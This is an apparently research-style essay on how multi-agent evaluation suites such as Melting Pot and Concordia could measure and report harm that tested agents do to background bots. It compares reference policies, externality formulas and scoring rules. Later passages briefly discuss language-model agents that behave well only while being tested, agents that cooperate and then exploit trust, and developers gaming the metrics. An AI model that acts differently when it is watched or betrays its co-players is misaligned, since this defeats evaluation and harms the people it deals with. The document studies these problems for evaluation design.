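The model multiplies seven terms, so a weakness in one ability lowers the whole prediction, and small differences in base chance have a large effect. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, the predicted score is $\rho^7$, so a base chance of 0.84 gives about 0.29 and one of 0.79 gives about 0.19.

The table shows some of the estimates for the best submission from the winning team and for submissions from two other teams.

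| Estimate | Team 1 (winner) | Team 5 | Team 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Prosocial newcomers | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Convention following | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Reciprocity | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Base chance | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The winner was much better as a visitor but had a lower estimate for reciprocity. Across the entries, higher scores went with a higher base chance, but not consistently with higher cooperative abilities. *Beyond the high score* suggests that the leading teams may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought little extra reward. This could apply to trained agents as well as hard-coded ones, since several trained entries also had high base chances.

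The evidence for individual abilities is limited. Some demands appeared in only a few scenarios, and the model predicted several entries' scores poorly. The model also didn't account for differences between the four games. The winner's low reciprocity estimate, for example, may partly reflect its poor results in the Prisoner's Dilemma rather than a general inability to reciprocate.

The ability profiles are estimated only from focal scores and the labels describing each scenario, not from the bots' returns. An "ability" is therefore a tendency to earn a high focal return when a particular demand is present, and an agent could raise its estimate by harming bots. For instance, if a scenario with cooperative visitors carried the label for prosocial newcomers, an agent that defected only against those visitors would earn more and appear better at dealing with them.

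## How can harm to background players be measured?

Researchers can measure harm to bots by running a scenario twice and comparing what the bots earn. The policy under test fills the focal places in one run, and a reference policy fills them in the other. The bots, the map and the number of players stay the same. Let $B(\pi)$ be the background per-capita return when the focal players follow policy $\pi$, and let $\pi_0$ be the reference policy. The externality of $\pi$ is

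$$E(\pi, \pi_0) = B(\pi) - B(\pi_0).$$

If the bots average a return of 12 alongside the tested agents and 20 alongside the reference agents, the externality is −8. Both figures have to be averages over many episodes, because returns also vary by chance.

The reference policy should replace all the focal players at once. Suppose two focal players in Commons Harvest: Partnership guard a room of apples, which lowers the bots' total reward by 30, and the bots could get in if either guard stopped. A researcher who replaced one guard at a time would attribute a loss of 30 to each, or 60 altogether. Replacing both at once gives the correct total of 30.

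### What should the reference policy do?

Whether a policy counts as harmful can depend on the reference it is compared with. In Externality Mushrooms, a red mushroom rewards only its eater, a green one gives every player 0.4, and a blue one gives 0.75 to everyone except the eater. Suppose a focal agent joins four bots and eats 60 red mushrooms and 20 green ones, and each bot gets 40 from the mushrooms that the bots eat, whichever policy fills the focal place. The table compares the agent with four possible references, using invented numbers of mushrooms.

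| Player in the focal place | Mushrooms it eats | Each bot's return | Tested agent's externality against this reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested agent | 60 red, 20 green | 48 | |
| Idle player | None | 40 | +8 |
| Random player | 4 red, 4 green, 4 blue | 44.6 | +3.4 |
| Another bot of the same kind | 50 green | 60 | −12 |
| Prosocial agent | 30 blue | 62.5 | −14.5 |

The bots are better off with this agent than with an idle player, but worse off than with another bot like themselves. Both results are correct, because the idle reference tests whether the agent did damage, while the stricter references test whether it did less for them than another player would have.

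The reference doesn't affect how policies rank within a scenario, because it cancels out when two of them are compared:

$$E(\pi_1, \pi_0) - E(\pi_2, \pi_0) = B(\pi_1) - B(\pi_2).$$

Raw background return is enough to show which of two agents is better for the bots, but showing whether either agent harms them, and in how many scenarios, requires a reference.

An idle player isn't always a neutral baseline. In Boat Race, a player who hasn't crossed the river by the end of a race is out for the rest of the episode. If one of the six players stands still, one of the five bots has nobody to row with and drops out. A partner who flails may leave that bot better off than an idle one would. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an idle player still holds one token of each kind, so a bot that always cooperates would earn 1.5 from an encounter with it, halfway between what it gets from a cooperator and from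 a defector.

Bots may also behave strangely next to an idle player if they never trained with one. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a similar problem with several models that wrote a medical report together. Rewarding each model by how much its contribution changed the report's quality worked slightly worse than a shared reward. The paper's explanation is that the change also depended on how well the model writing the final report handled an unfamiliar gap in its input.

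Random players are easy to test, since Melting Pot already uses them to normalise scores. However, they also do harm. In Allelopathic Harvest, one of the ten actions fires the zapping beam, so a random player tries to zap on about a tenth of its steps. An agent that zapped bots occasionally could look harmless by comparison.

A random reference can also make inaction look harmful. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied an AI assistant that helps one user in a small grid world while a bystander pursues its own goals. They define the harm to the bystander as

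$$D_B(\pi_A, \pi_A^{\text{ref}}) = J_B(\pi_A^{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A).$$

This is the externality with its sign reversed, except that $J_B$ measures how much the bystander's actions influence what happens next, not the bystander's reward. In one layout, a box traps the bystander in a corner at the start. The assistant learned to leave the box there because the user never needed that corner. A random assistant would sometimes move the box, so the trained assistant counts as harmful. It would probably count as harmless if compared with an idle assistant, which would also leave the bystander trapped.

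A baseline of more bots of the same kind suits visitor mode, where it shows whether a newcomer is as good for the bots as the player it replaced. But the newcomer is then judged only against the bots' own behaviour. In a Territory scenario full of aggressive bots, an agent could attack its neighbours and still have a positive externality if it attacked less than another aggressive bot would.

A prosocial agent usually sets a higher standard if it has learned the game. In the 2021 experiment, the prosocial agents had not learned the Chemistry games, and the bots did worse with them. A self-interested agent could look beneficial in those games only because the reference agent had not learned to play.

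*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen et al., 2021) lists three other baselines from earlier research on side effects: the state of the world at the start, the state if the agent had done nothing from the start, and the state if it did nothing on the current step. The starting state is a poor baseline for Clean Up, where the river gets dirtier on its own. The one-step baseline can miss harm that is already under way, because an agent standing in a doorway still blocks it when it does nothing. The baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start avoids both problems.

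In most Melting Pot scenarios, it is useful to compare how well the background bots do with the tested policy against how well they do with an idle player or another bot of the same kind in its place. If they do worse than with the idle player, the policy has probably actively harmed them. The policy has probably just failed to contribute if they do at least as well as with the idle player but worse than with another bot.

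### Collective return and the price of a gain

Researchers also have to choose which returns to compare. The table uses the payoffs worked out earlier to show what happens when a focal agent stops cooperating with a cooperative bot, with cooperation as the baseline.

| Game | Focal agent's gain | Bot's loss | Change in collective return | Bot's loss per unit of focal gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins (100 coins) | 25 | 75 | −50 | 3 |
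| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Chicken | 2 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 |

Background return falls in all three games, but collective return rises when a focal player plays hawk against a dove. If $g$ is the focal players' total gain and $h$ is the bots' loss per unit of that gain, collective return changes by $g(1-h)$. It falls only when the bots lose more than the focal players gain ($h > 1$).

The ratio $h$ should use total returns, because per-capita figures can understate it. In the Chicken scenario where seven bots each forgive one hawk move, the focal agent can gain 14 while the bots lose 7 in total, so $h$ is 0.5. Using the bots' average loss of 1 instead would give 0.07.

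The ratio also works only when the focal players profit from the harm. It is undefined when they gain nothing, and negative when they lose reward too, as an agent does by flailing in Boat Race. It can be very large when the gain is small, so it is best reported next to the externality.

One use of the ratio is to show how much weight an agent would have to give the bots before it stopped harming them. Alamdari and colleagues train an agent on its own reward plus a weighted share of the rewards of others acting at the same time:

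$$r(s,a,s') = \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(r_{ij})\, r_j^{(i)}(s,a,s').$$

Here $r_1$ is the agent's own reward when action $a$ takes the game from state $s$ to state $s'$. The weights $\alpha$ are called "caring coefficients". The agent may not know what the others are rewarded for, so the formula averages over possible reward functions $r_j^{(i)}$ for each agent $i$, using their probabilities $P(r_{ij})$.

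If the agent gives its own reward a weight of 1 and the bot's reward a weight of $\alpha$, harming the bot lowers the agent's weighted total when $\alpha h > 1$, where $h$ is the reward the bot loses per unit the agent gains. This requires $\alpha$ to exceed 1/3 in Coins, 2/3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in Chicken, so in Chicken an agent that valued the bot's reward as much as its own would still play hawk against a dove.

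Alamdari and colleagues tested the formula in a small crafting game. Two agents each had to build a box in a factory, and there was only one key. The second agent followed fixed rules, while the first learned with different weights on the second agent's reward.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's return | Second agent's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
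| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

With the lowest weights, the first agent left with the key and the second could never finish. Returning the key lowered the first agent's return by 1 and raised the second's by 90, so the behaviour changed at a weight of 1/90, or about 0.011. With a weight above 1, the first agent let the other use the key first. This raised the second agent's return by 8 but left the total at −58, so collective return can't distinguish this policy from the previous one.

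The experiment shows that a small weight can prevent a large harm, but it was a simple case in which the researchers set both agents' rewards. Alamdari and colleagues warn that different agents may receive rewards on very different scales, which makes the weights hard to choose. Averaging externalities across Melting Pot's games has the same problem.

### One victim among many bots

An average can hide serious harm to one bot. Suppose seven bots in Territory would each earn 20 alongside the reference policy. The next table shows three ways a focal policy might affect them. The last column averages only the losses, so one bot's gain can't cancel another's loss.

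| Outcome | Mean return | Lowest return | Equality | Average, counting only losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One bot gets nothing, the others are unaffected | 17.1 | 0 | 0.86 | −2.9 |
| One bot gets nothing, the others take over its walls | 20 | 0 | 0.86 | −2.9 |
| Every bot loses the same amount | 17.1 | 17.1 | 1.00 | −2.9 |

In the third row, the externality is zero even though one bot has lost everything. The lowest return and the equality metric both show this loss, but the equality metric does not show the harm in the last row.

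The victim may also change between episodes, leaving each bot's average return looking normal. To detect this, researchers can record the lowest bot return in each episode, average these minimums, and compare the result with the same average under the reference policy. Picking the bot with the largest measured loss would exaggerate the harm because, by chance, one of seven bots will usually do worse than expected.

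The choice of measure also affects what an agent learns when researchers train on it. In another of Alamdari and colleagues' examples, an agent plays with a doll and then leaves it for the next agent, who could be any of several. When the agent maximised the others' expected return, it left the doll close to most of them. When it maximised their worst-case return, it reduced the distance for whoever was furthest away. When only losses counted, it left the doll where it had found it, because any move would have made things worse for one agent.

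Giving some agents more weight than others can create new victims. In a third example, the shortest path to an exit crosses a garden, and the garden's owner loses 20 each time someone walks through it. An agent that gave the owner a weight of 1 walked around the garden. When the weight was 10, the agent took a loss of 50 to build a fence, which forced a third agent to take the longer path too.

### Which focal player did the harm?

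The externality describes the focal population as a whole. To find out how much each member contributed, researchers could adapt difference rewards, a method for training agents that share a common reward. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) gives the formula as

$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i}),$$

where $G$ is the reward of the whole system, $z$ describes the state and the agents' actions, and $z_{-i}$ is the same situation without agent $i$'s contribution. Anything agent $i$ does to increase $D_i$ also increases $G$, because the second term doesn't depend on agent $i$. If $G$ were the bots' total return, $D_i$ would be the externality of one focal player. If $G$ were the collective return, as is more usual, playing hawk against a dove would still count as an improvement.

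Many versions replace the agent's action with a default action instead of removing the agent, which again raises the problem of choosing a reference. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) notes that the choice "can be problematic" and describes an alternative, aristocrat utility, which compares an action's result with the average result under the agent's own policy. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) selects the default action from the agent's past experience.

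These solutions help an agent learn which of its actions work better than usual, but they are unsuitable for measuring harm, which requires a reference from outside the agent. They would compare an agent that zapped bots at every opportunity with its own habit of zapping them. Aristocrat utility averaged over the agent's policy is always zero, however much harm the policy does.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, deal with harm that several robots cause together, such as blocking a corridor with large shelves. Let $P$ be the current penalty for the side effect, $P^*$ the largest possible penalty, and $P_i^{\min}$ the lowest penalty that robot $i$ could have achieved by changing only the things it controls. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, robot $i$'s share of the blame is

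$$\text{blame}_i = \frac{b_i}{\sum_k b_k}\,P, \qquad b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(P^* + P - P_i^{\min}\right).$$

Suppose the penalty is 6 out of a possible 10. One robot could have reduced it to 2, and the other couldn't have reduced it at all. Their values of $b$ are 7 and 5, so the first gets 3.5 of the blame and the second gets 2.5. The formula puts more blame on the robot that could have helped, but still gives a large share to the one that couldn't.

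The method did reduce side effects in a test with two wheeled robots making deliveries. With the blame formula, robots spent 10.3% of their time in states that caused side effects, compared with 40.3% when they ignored side effects, 38.9% with difference rewards and 46.8% with an adapted version of the *Be Considerate* method. The test was small, used only one map and measured damage to imaginary coral rather than to another agent. It shows that the formula can be useful for training, but not that it divides blame fairly.

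### Harm that returns don't show

No measure based on returns can detect an attack on one of Territory's inert bots, because these bots earn nothing whether or not they stay in the game. To detect such attacks, researchers would need a record of what happened during the game. The software already registers events such as zaps, and Leibo and colleagues explain that these events can depend on who was involved. A tester could therefore count focal players' hits on bots separately from their hits on each other, and record how long each bot was frozen or out of the game.

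Event counts need interpretation, because a hit removes a player for good in Territory, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it only starts an encounter that may benefit both players. Counting hits also misses harm done without an attack, such as using up a shared resource.

Harm can also be measured by what a bot is still able to do. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward based on whether other agents can still begin the tasks they might want to perform. An inert bot could begin many tasks if it chose to, but none after being removed, so this measure would register the loss.

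As Yang and colleagues define it, influence is the mutual information between the bystander's actions and the state a few steps later, or roughly how much knowing the actions helps predict that state. A bot that always does nothing has zero influence even while it is still in the game, so this measure would not detect its removal. An older version of the measure avoids this problem by considering the actions an agent could take rather than those it does take.

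Measuring an active bystander's influence can reveal interference that has little to do with rewards. Yang and colleagues tested two kinds of assistant, each with four levels of ability, on 100 random layouts per level. The assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on its kind and level of ability. Both extremes came from assistants that could freeze the bystander. The rate was 96% when the assistant inferred the user's goal and worked towards it, and 27% when it tried to increase the user's influence. Because the layouts were the same, the difference came from what the assistants had learned, so researchers can't judge how harmful a policy will be from the game alone.

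Bots trained on altered rewards raise a different problem, because they may not pursue the reward that researchers count. In Bach or Stravinsky, two players earn reward only if they make the same choice. A "Stravinsky fan" gets 3 when both choose Stravinsky and 2 when both choose Bach. In one scenario that Agapiou and colleagues describe, the designers trained a bot that is a Stravinsky fan to always choose Bach. If a focal agent chose Stravinsky to give the bot its better outcome, both players would get nothing.

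Counting the game's ordinary reward assumes that the bot values what any other player in its place would value. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) makes a similar assumption when it projects an agent's own rewards onto others. Counting the reward that each bot was trained on instead can give absurd results. For example, a Boat Race bot that was trained with a reward for paddling would lose nothing when its partner flailed. The ordinary reward is the better choice if the bots are meant to stand in for people playing the game, as long as nobody reads it as a record of what the bots want.

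Altruistic bots rarely eat, so their loss by this measure can only be small. A Clean Up bot that would eat only five apples in an episode can lose at most 5, even if focal players keep it out of the game throughout, while a bot that would eat 100 apples can lose 100. Reporting the loss as a percentage of the reference return would make the two cases comparable, but percentages are meaningless in games such as Coins, where that return can be close to zero or negative.

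Resident mode has a statistical problem too, because many of its scenarios have only one or two bots. Suppose a single bot's return typically varies by 20 from one episode to the next (its standard deviation). With 80 episodes for each policy, the number used in the 2023 final, the standard error of the externality is

$$20\sqrt{\frac{2}{80}} \approx 3.2,$$

so a real loss of 3 could easily pass for chance. Seven bots with independent returns would reduce the error to about 1.2, though bots in the same episode share some of their luck, so the actual improvement would be smaller. A tester with one bot could get the same precision from 560 episodes per policy. At 1,000 steps each, the two sets of episodes would take about 1.1 million steps, roughly a thousandth of the billion steps for which Leibo and colleagues trained each agent.

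## Should evaluation suites report harm to co-players, and should it count towards the score?

Publishing the bots' return next to the focal score is easy to justify, because it takes little effort to collect and readers can't work it out from the focal score, but letting it change the ranking is harder to justify. A suite could disqualify policies that push the bots' return below a minimum, or add the bots' return to the score with some weight. Somebody has to choose that minimum or weight, and the choice can determine which policy ranks first.

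### How each proposal would change a ranking

Suppose four agents enter a contest with a single scenario, which has four focal players and four bots. When the focal players stand idle, the bots earn 20 each. The Raider attacks bots and takes their resources. The Trader cooperates with bots that cooperate and resists those that don't. The Loner gathers what it needs away from everyone else. The Pushover helps every bot, including the ones that take advantage of it. All the returns are invented averages per player.

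| Agent | Focal score | Bots' return | Meets a minimum of 15? | Score with weight 0.5 | Score with weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raider | 60 | 5 | No | 62.5 | 65 |
| Trader | 50 | 30 | Yes | 65 | 80 |
| Loner | 40 | 20 | Yes | 50 | 60 |
| Pushover | 20 | 65 | Yes | 52.5 | 85 |

If the suite publishes the bots' return but doesn't count it towards the score, the Raider still comes first. But readers can see that the bots earned 15 less with the Raider than with idle players. Someone choosing an agent to deploy might prefer the Trader, which earns 10 less than the Raider but leaves each bot with 25 more.

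A minimum of 15 disqualifies the Raider and puts the Trader first. It also lets a policy reduce the bots' return from 20 to 15 without penalty, and chance can decide whether a policy near the minimum passes. If a policy leaves a lone bot with a true average return of 16, and that return has a standard deviation of 20 across episodes, the bot's average over 80 episodes has a standard error of about 2.2. The policy would then fall below the minimum about one time in three. The minimum would also have to apply to each scenario separately, because otherwise a team could offset attacks on bots in Territory with apples for bots in Clean Up.

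Suppose the score is $F + wB$, where $F$ is the focal score, $B$ is the bots' return, and $w$ is the weight given to that return. The Raider wins if $w$ is below 0.4, the Trader wins if it is between 0.4 and about 0.86, and the Pushover wins above that. Nothing in the game determines which weight is right.

Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, estimate such weights from business history. Their suite has twenty abstract games in which players both cooperate and compete. One of its reward settings gives player $i$

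$$U_i = \pi_i + \sum_{j \neq i} D_{ij}\,\pi_j,$$

plus further terms for effects such as trust. Here $\pi_i$ is the player's own payoff and $D_{ij}$ is the weight it gives to player $j$'s payoff. In a game based on a joint venture between Samsung and Sony, Sony gives Samsung's payoff a weight of 0.86 and Samsung gives Sony's a weight of 0.64, because Sony depended more on Samsung's factories than the reverse. These weights measure how much one player needs another. An agent hardly needs a stranger it will meet once, so on this method the stranger's losses would count for almost nothing.

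Another option is to subtract only losses, which makes the score $F - w\max(0,\ 20 - B)$. The Raider then gets $60 - 15w$ and the other three keep their focal scores. The Trader ranks first if $w$ is above two thirds, and the Pushover never gains from being exploited. However, the ranking now depends on the reference policy, which doesn't affect the ranking under the plain weighted sum. If the reference were another group of bots, and the original bots earned 35 beside that group, the Loner would lose points too, although it does the original bots no harm compared with idle players.

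Researchers could also combine the returns without a weighted sum. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to judge an outcome for two players: the sum of their payoffs, the lower payoff, and the product of each player's gain over its worst possible payoff. The table applies them to Melting Pot's version of Chicken, where the worst possible payoff is 0.

| Outcome | Sum | Lower payoff | Product |
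|---|---|---|---|
| Two doves (3 and 3) | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Hawk and dove (5 and 2) | 7 | 2 | 10 |

In Chicken, only scoring by the lower of the two players' payoffs favours both playing dove. A suite that used the sum or the product would still give a focal agent credit for exploiting a bot that always plays dove.

### The case for publishing the bots' return

The main reason to publish the figure is that the bots stand in for people whom deployed agents might meet, as the designers said in 2021. Leibo and colleagues expected the measure to be useful for AI safety research, which already studied harmful side effects. A company choosing between the Raider and the Trader would want to know how each treats strangers, even if it cared only about avoiding complaints and lawsuits.

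Researchers can also record the bots' return during test runs they already carry out, and comparing it with a reference policy needs few extra episodes. *Beyond the high score* draws on 81,600 episodes that 26 submissions played in the final of the 2023 contest. One reference policy playing 80 episodes in each of the 51 scenarios would have added 4,080 episodes, or 5%, and the organisers could have used the same results for every submission. Even the several-fold increase in episodes that single-bot scenarios need would have been feasible.

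A third reason applies to suites that present their scores as measures of cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* announcement, for a contest between language-model agents, repeats the 2023 contest's definition of cooperative intelligence, which includes promoting social welfare. It then says that average returns will determine the ranking. Readers who see only the ranking may assume that the winner was good for the other players too, and they need the other players' returns to check this.

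A suite could reasonably leave out a second measure that nearly always agreed with the first. Cobben and colleagues report only the sum of payoffs because the same outcomes are best on all three of their measures in 90% of their scenarios. This reason doesn't apply to Melting Pot, because in the 2021 experiment the ranking by bots' returns was on average the reverse of the ranking by focal score.

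### Objections

Measuring harm to bots helps show how an agent behaves, even though bots have no welfare and so, in one sense, nobody is worse off when an agent attacks them. Engineers likewise measure the forces on a crash-test dummy, which feels nothing. The comparison depends on how closely the bots resemble people. An inert bot in Territory resembles hardly anyone, whereas the Concordia organisers modelled their background players on common human patterns, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. The bots' lack of welfare is a stronger objection to weighting harm in the score than to reporting it. If a bot's lost apples are only a rough sign of what might happen to a person, it is hard to defend any exact exchange rate between those apples and the agent's own.

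Harm is unavoidable in some games. In a zero-sum game between one focal player and one bot, if the focal player's return is $F$, the bot's is $-F$, so the weighted score is $(1-w)F$. A weight below 1 leaves the ranking unchanged, a weight of 1 gives every agent zero, and a weight above 1 reverses the ranking. The bot's return adds no information, so suites can leave it out, as Leibo and colleagues did. Suites can also leave out the bots' return for roles such as the predator in Predator-Prey, where the task is to hunt the other side.

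Agents may also harm bots in self-defence or to protect a shared resource, and contest organisers want them to be able to do this. In the 2024 Concordia contest, scenarios that called for discouraging antisocial behaviour lowered the average agent's expected score by ten to twenty percentage points, and the lowest-scoring agents were especially weak at discouraging such behaviour.

Punishment can greatly reduce total reward, though. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which tests strategies written by language models, uses a version of Clean Up in which firing the penalty beam takes 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's. If everyone's reward counts equally, one hit has to lead to at least 51 extra apples to make up for the loss, perhaps by getting a free rider to clean. But if that free rider were the only bot in the scenario, a rule setting a minimum for background returns would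 not count any apples the focal players gained, and it could disqualify a policy for protecting the river.

Published returns don't have this effect, but readers could still misinterpret them. Suites can reduce the risk by reporting returns separately for each scenario, with a description of the bots and a count of how often each player attacked first. Readers could then distinguish a low return for an aggressive bot from a low return for one that always cooperates.

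Under a weighted score, an agent can also rank highly by letting others exploit it, as the Pushover does. This problem also arises in practice. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put five different language models together in a version of Clean Up with hidden rules. One cooperative agent kept the apples growing for everyone, at a cost to its own return. The focal score would give that agent too little credit, while a large enough weight could rank it above an agent that got the others to share the cleaning. Reporting both returns lets a reader tell a Pushover (20 and 65) from a Trader (50 and 30).

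Publishing several numbers makes it harder to say which agent is best, but a single kind of return can also produce conflicting rankings. The Concordia organisers ranked agents mainly by Elo, the rating system used in chess, then applied several voting methods to the same results. The agent that later won the final ranked fourth by Elo, second by one voting method, eighth by another and thirteenth by a third.

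Combining different measures can also hide information readers need. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scores language models separately on behaviour, reasoning and communication in 24 games. The table shows two related models' scores in the most complex group of games. The averages are calculated from those scores.

| Model | Behaviour | Reasoning | Communication | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
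| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 74.8 | 75.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 | 76.7 |

The averages are almost the same, although one model is much better at reasoning and much worse at communicating. A suite that needs one official ranking can rank by the focal score and still report the bots' return beside it.

Finally, developers can game any number that a suite reports, and they have the strongest reason to do so when it affects the ranking. If the suite sets a minimum return for bots, a team can program its agents to harm bots until the bots' return approaches that minimum. A team can also offset robbing one bot by enriching another if the suite uses a weighted average. Teams have less reason to try either when the figure is published but doesn't count towards a prize.

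Agents might also behave well only while being tested, or only until betrayal benefits them. Cobben and colleagues searched the written reasoning of ten language models for signs of the first problem and found them in 0.34% of samples on average, and in no more than 2% for any model. This is limited reassurance, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and newer models may recognise tests more often.

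Xie and colleagues warn about the second problem, in which an agent cooperates for several rounds and then exploits the other players' trust. This changes the bots' return very little. In a 50-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a single betrayal in the last round reduces a cooperative bot's total from 150 to 147. Xie and colleagues also examine the agents' stated reasons, which can reveal opportunism behind cooperative behaviour. Melting Pot's agents don't give reasons, so researchers would have to look at when the bots lost reward as well as how much they lost.

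### What other suites report

Several recent suites count every player's return, but mostly because every player is under test. In their main experiment, Guo and colleagues form teams of five copies of the same language model and report the average return per agent. *GT-HarmBench* reports how often models playing against themselves choose the action with the highest total payoff. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* judges each episode by four social measures, including equality between the players' returns. *SocialJax* (2025), a fast version of several games like those in Melting Pot, has its own measures of cooperative and competitive behaviour and compares agents trained on individual reward with agents trained on common reward.

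Tests in which copies of an agent play each other, such as Melting Pot's universalization mode, can't show how the agent treats strangers. The average score can also hide which agents do the work. Guo and colleagues found that as their agents learned the hidden rules of the cleaning game, fewer of them cleaned.

*Coopetition-Gym v1* comes closer to a test for harm to co-players. Pant and Yu train agents under three reward settings: each player's own payoff, the weighted sum described above, and the average payoff of all players. The payoff rules stay the same, but each setting produces its own ranking of algorithms. Pant and Yu present this as a way to test whether an algorithm's lead depends on the choice of reward. A suite could do the same for weighted scores by publishing rankings for several weights instead of justifying a single one.

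The suite also includes an audit for exploitation. In one part, all players contribute the same share of their resources, then the first player halves its contribution while the others keep theirs the same. If the first player gains and the others lose, Pant and Yu classify the outcome as exploitative. In another part, the first player cooperates, then abruptly stops. None of the 504 tests of this kind was exploitative. When the player reduced its cooperation gradually near the end, it gained at its partners' expense in six of the twenty games, by at most 0.41% of the baseline return.

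The audit uses fixed actions, so its results describe the games rather than the agents and are the same for every algorithm. It can show that exploitation would be rewarded in a game, but not that a particular trained agent would exploit others. The measure Melting Pot lacks would show what happened to the bots when a particular agent played.

### Can organisers avoid the problem by choosing cooperative scenarios?

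The organisers of the 2024 Concordia contest tried to make a separate measure of harm unnecessary. Their report on the results, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describes "cooperation-eliciting" scenarios, in which an agent does well if and only if it takes opportunities for mutual gain. This condition is stricter than the one for the 2023 contest, whose scenarios only had to make cooperation possible. If every scenario met the stricter condition, an agent could not get a high score by exploiting its co-players.

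Ideally, the organisers would have scored an agent by the share of players who ended up cooperating with one another. This would also have avoided comparing one player's welfare with another's. They used individual returns instead, reasoning that agents needed to cooperate skilfully to earn high returns. They say defection "typically" lowered an agent's own performance, which allows for exceptions.

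Two of the contest's games show how exceptions could arise. In Haggling, merchants negotiate the price of fruit. Suppose an apple is worth 1 coin to the seller and 5 to the buyer. At a price of 2, the seller gains 1 and the buyer gains 3, and at a price of 4 those gains are reversed. Both deals benefit both sides, so either one meets the condition, but a focal seller scores higher at the price that leaves the buyer with less. Reality Show includes rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If a background player always cooperated, as a naive altruist might, a focal agent would earn more by defecting against it.

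The organisers also departed from the condition on purpose in the final tests, including some uncooperative background players to see whether agents could adapt to them. They acknowledge that the test scenarios contained several opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour.

Some evidence suggests that the design worked as intended. A language model rated the agents on traits such as fairness and empathy after reading their logs, and agents with better ratings tended to earn more. But a few of the best agents could still have exploited their co-players, and the ratings rely on a language model's judgement. The co-players' returns would have been a more direct test. If the scenarios met the condition, no agent should have earned a high return while leaving its co-players worse off than if they had not interacted with it.

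Choosing scenarios this way therefore shifts the problem to the organisers, who must show that no policy gains from harm in any scenario, including policies they haven't thought of. An audit like the one in *Coopetition-Gym v1* could help them find scenarios that reward harm before a contest, and background returns could reveal the ones they missed. Better labels would also help, though they wouldn't show what happened to the co-players. *Beyond the high score* recommends that organisers describe each scenario's cooperative demands more fully and avoid duplicates, partly to make weaknesses harder to exploit.

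Even a perfect choice of scenarios would leave out a situation that agents will meet in the real world, where they could gain by exploiting people. The results of Cobben and colleagues show how much a test can miss by leaving such situations out. When each player's own interest led to the best joint outcome, all 15 language models chose well at least 96% of the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the action best for both players in 98% of cases and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. Concordia's scenarios contain short-term temptations, so they are harder than the first kind of game. But if cooperation always benefits the agent in the end, a selfish agent that plans ahead will behave much like one that cares what happens to its co-players.
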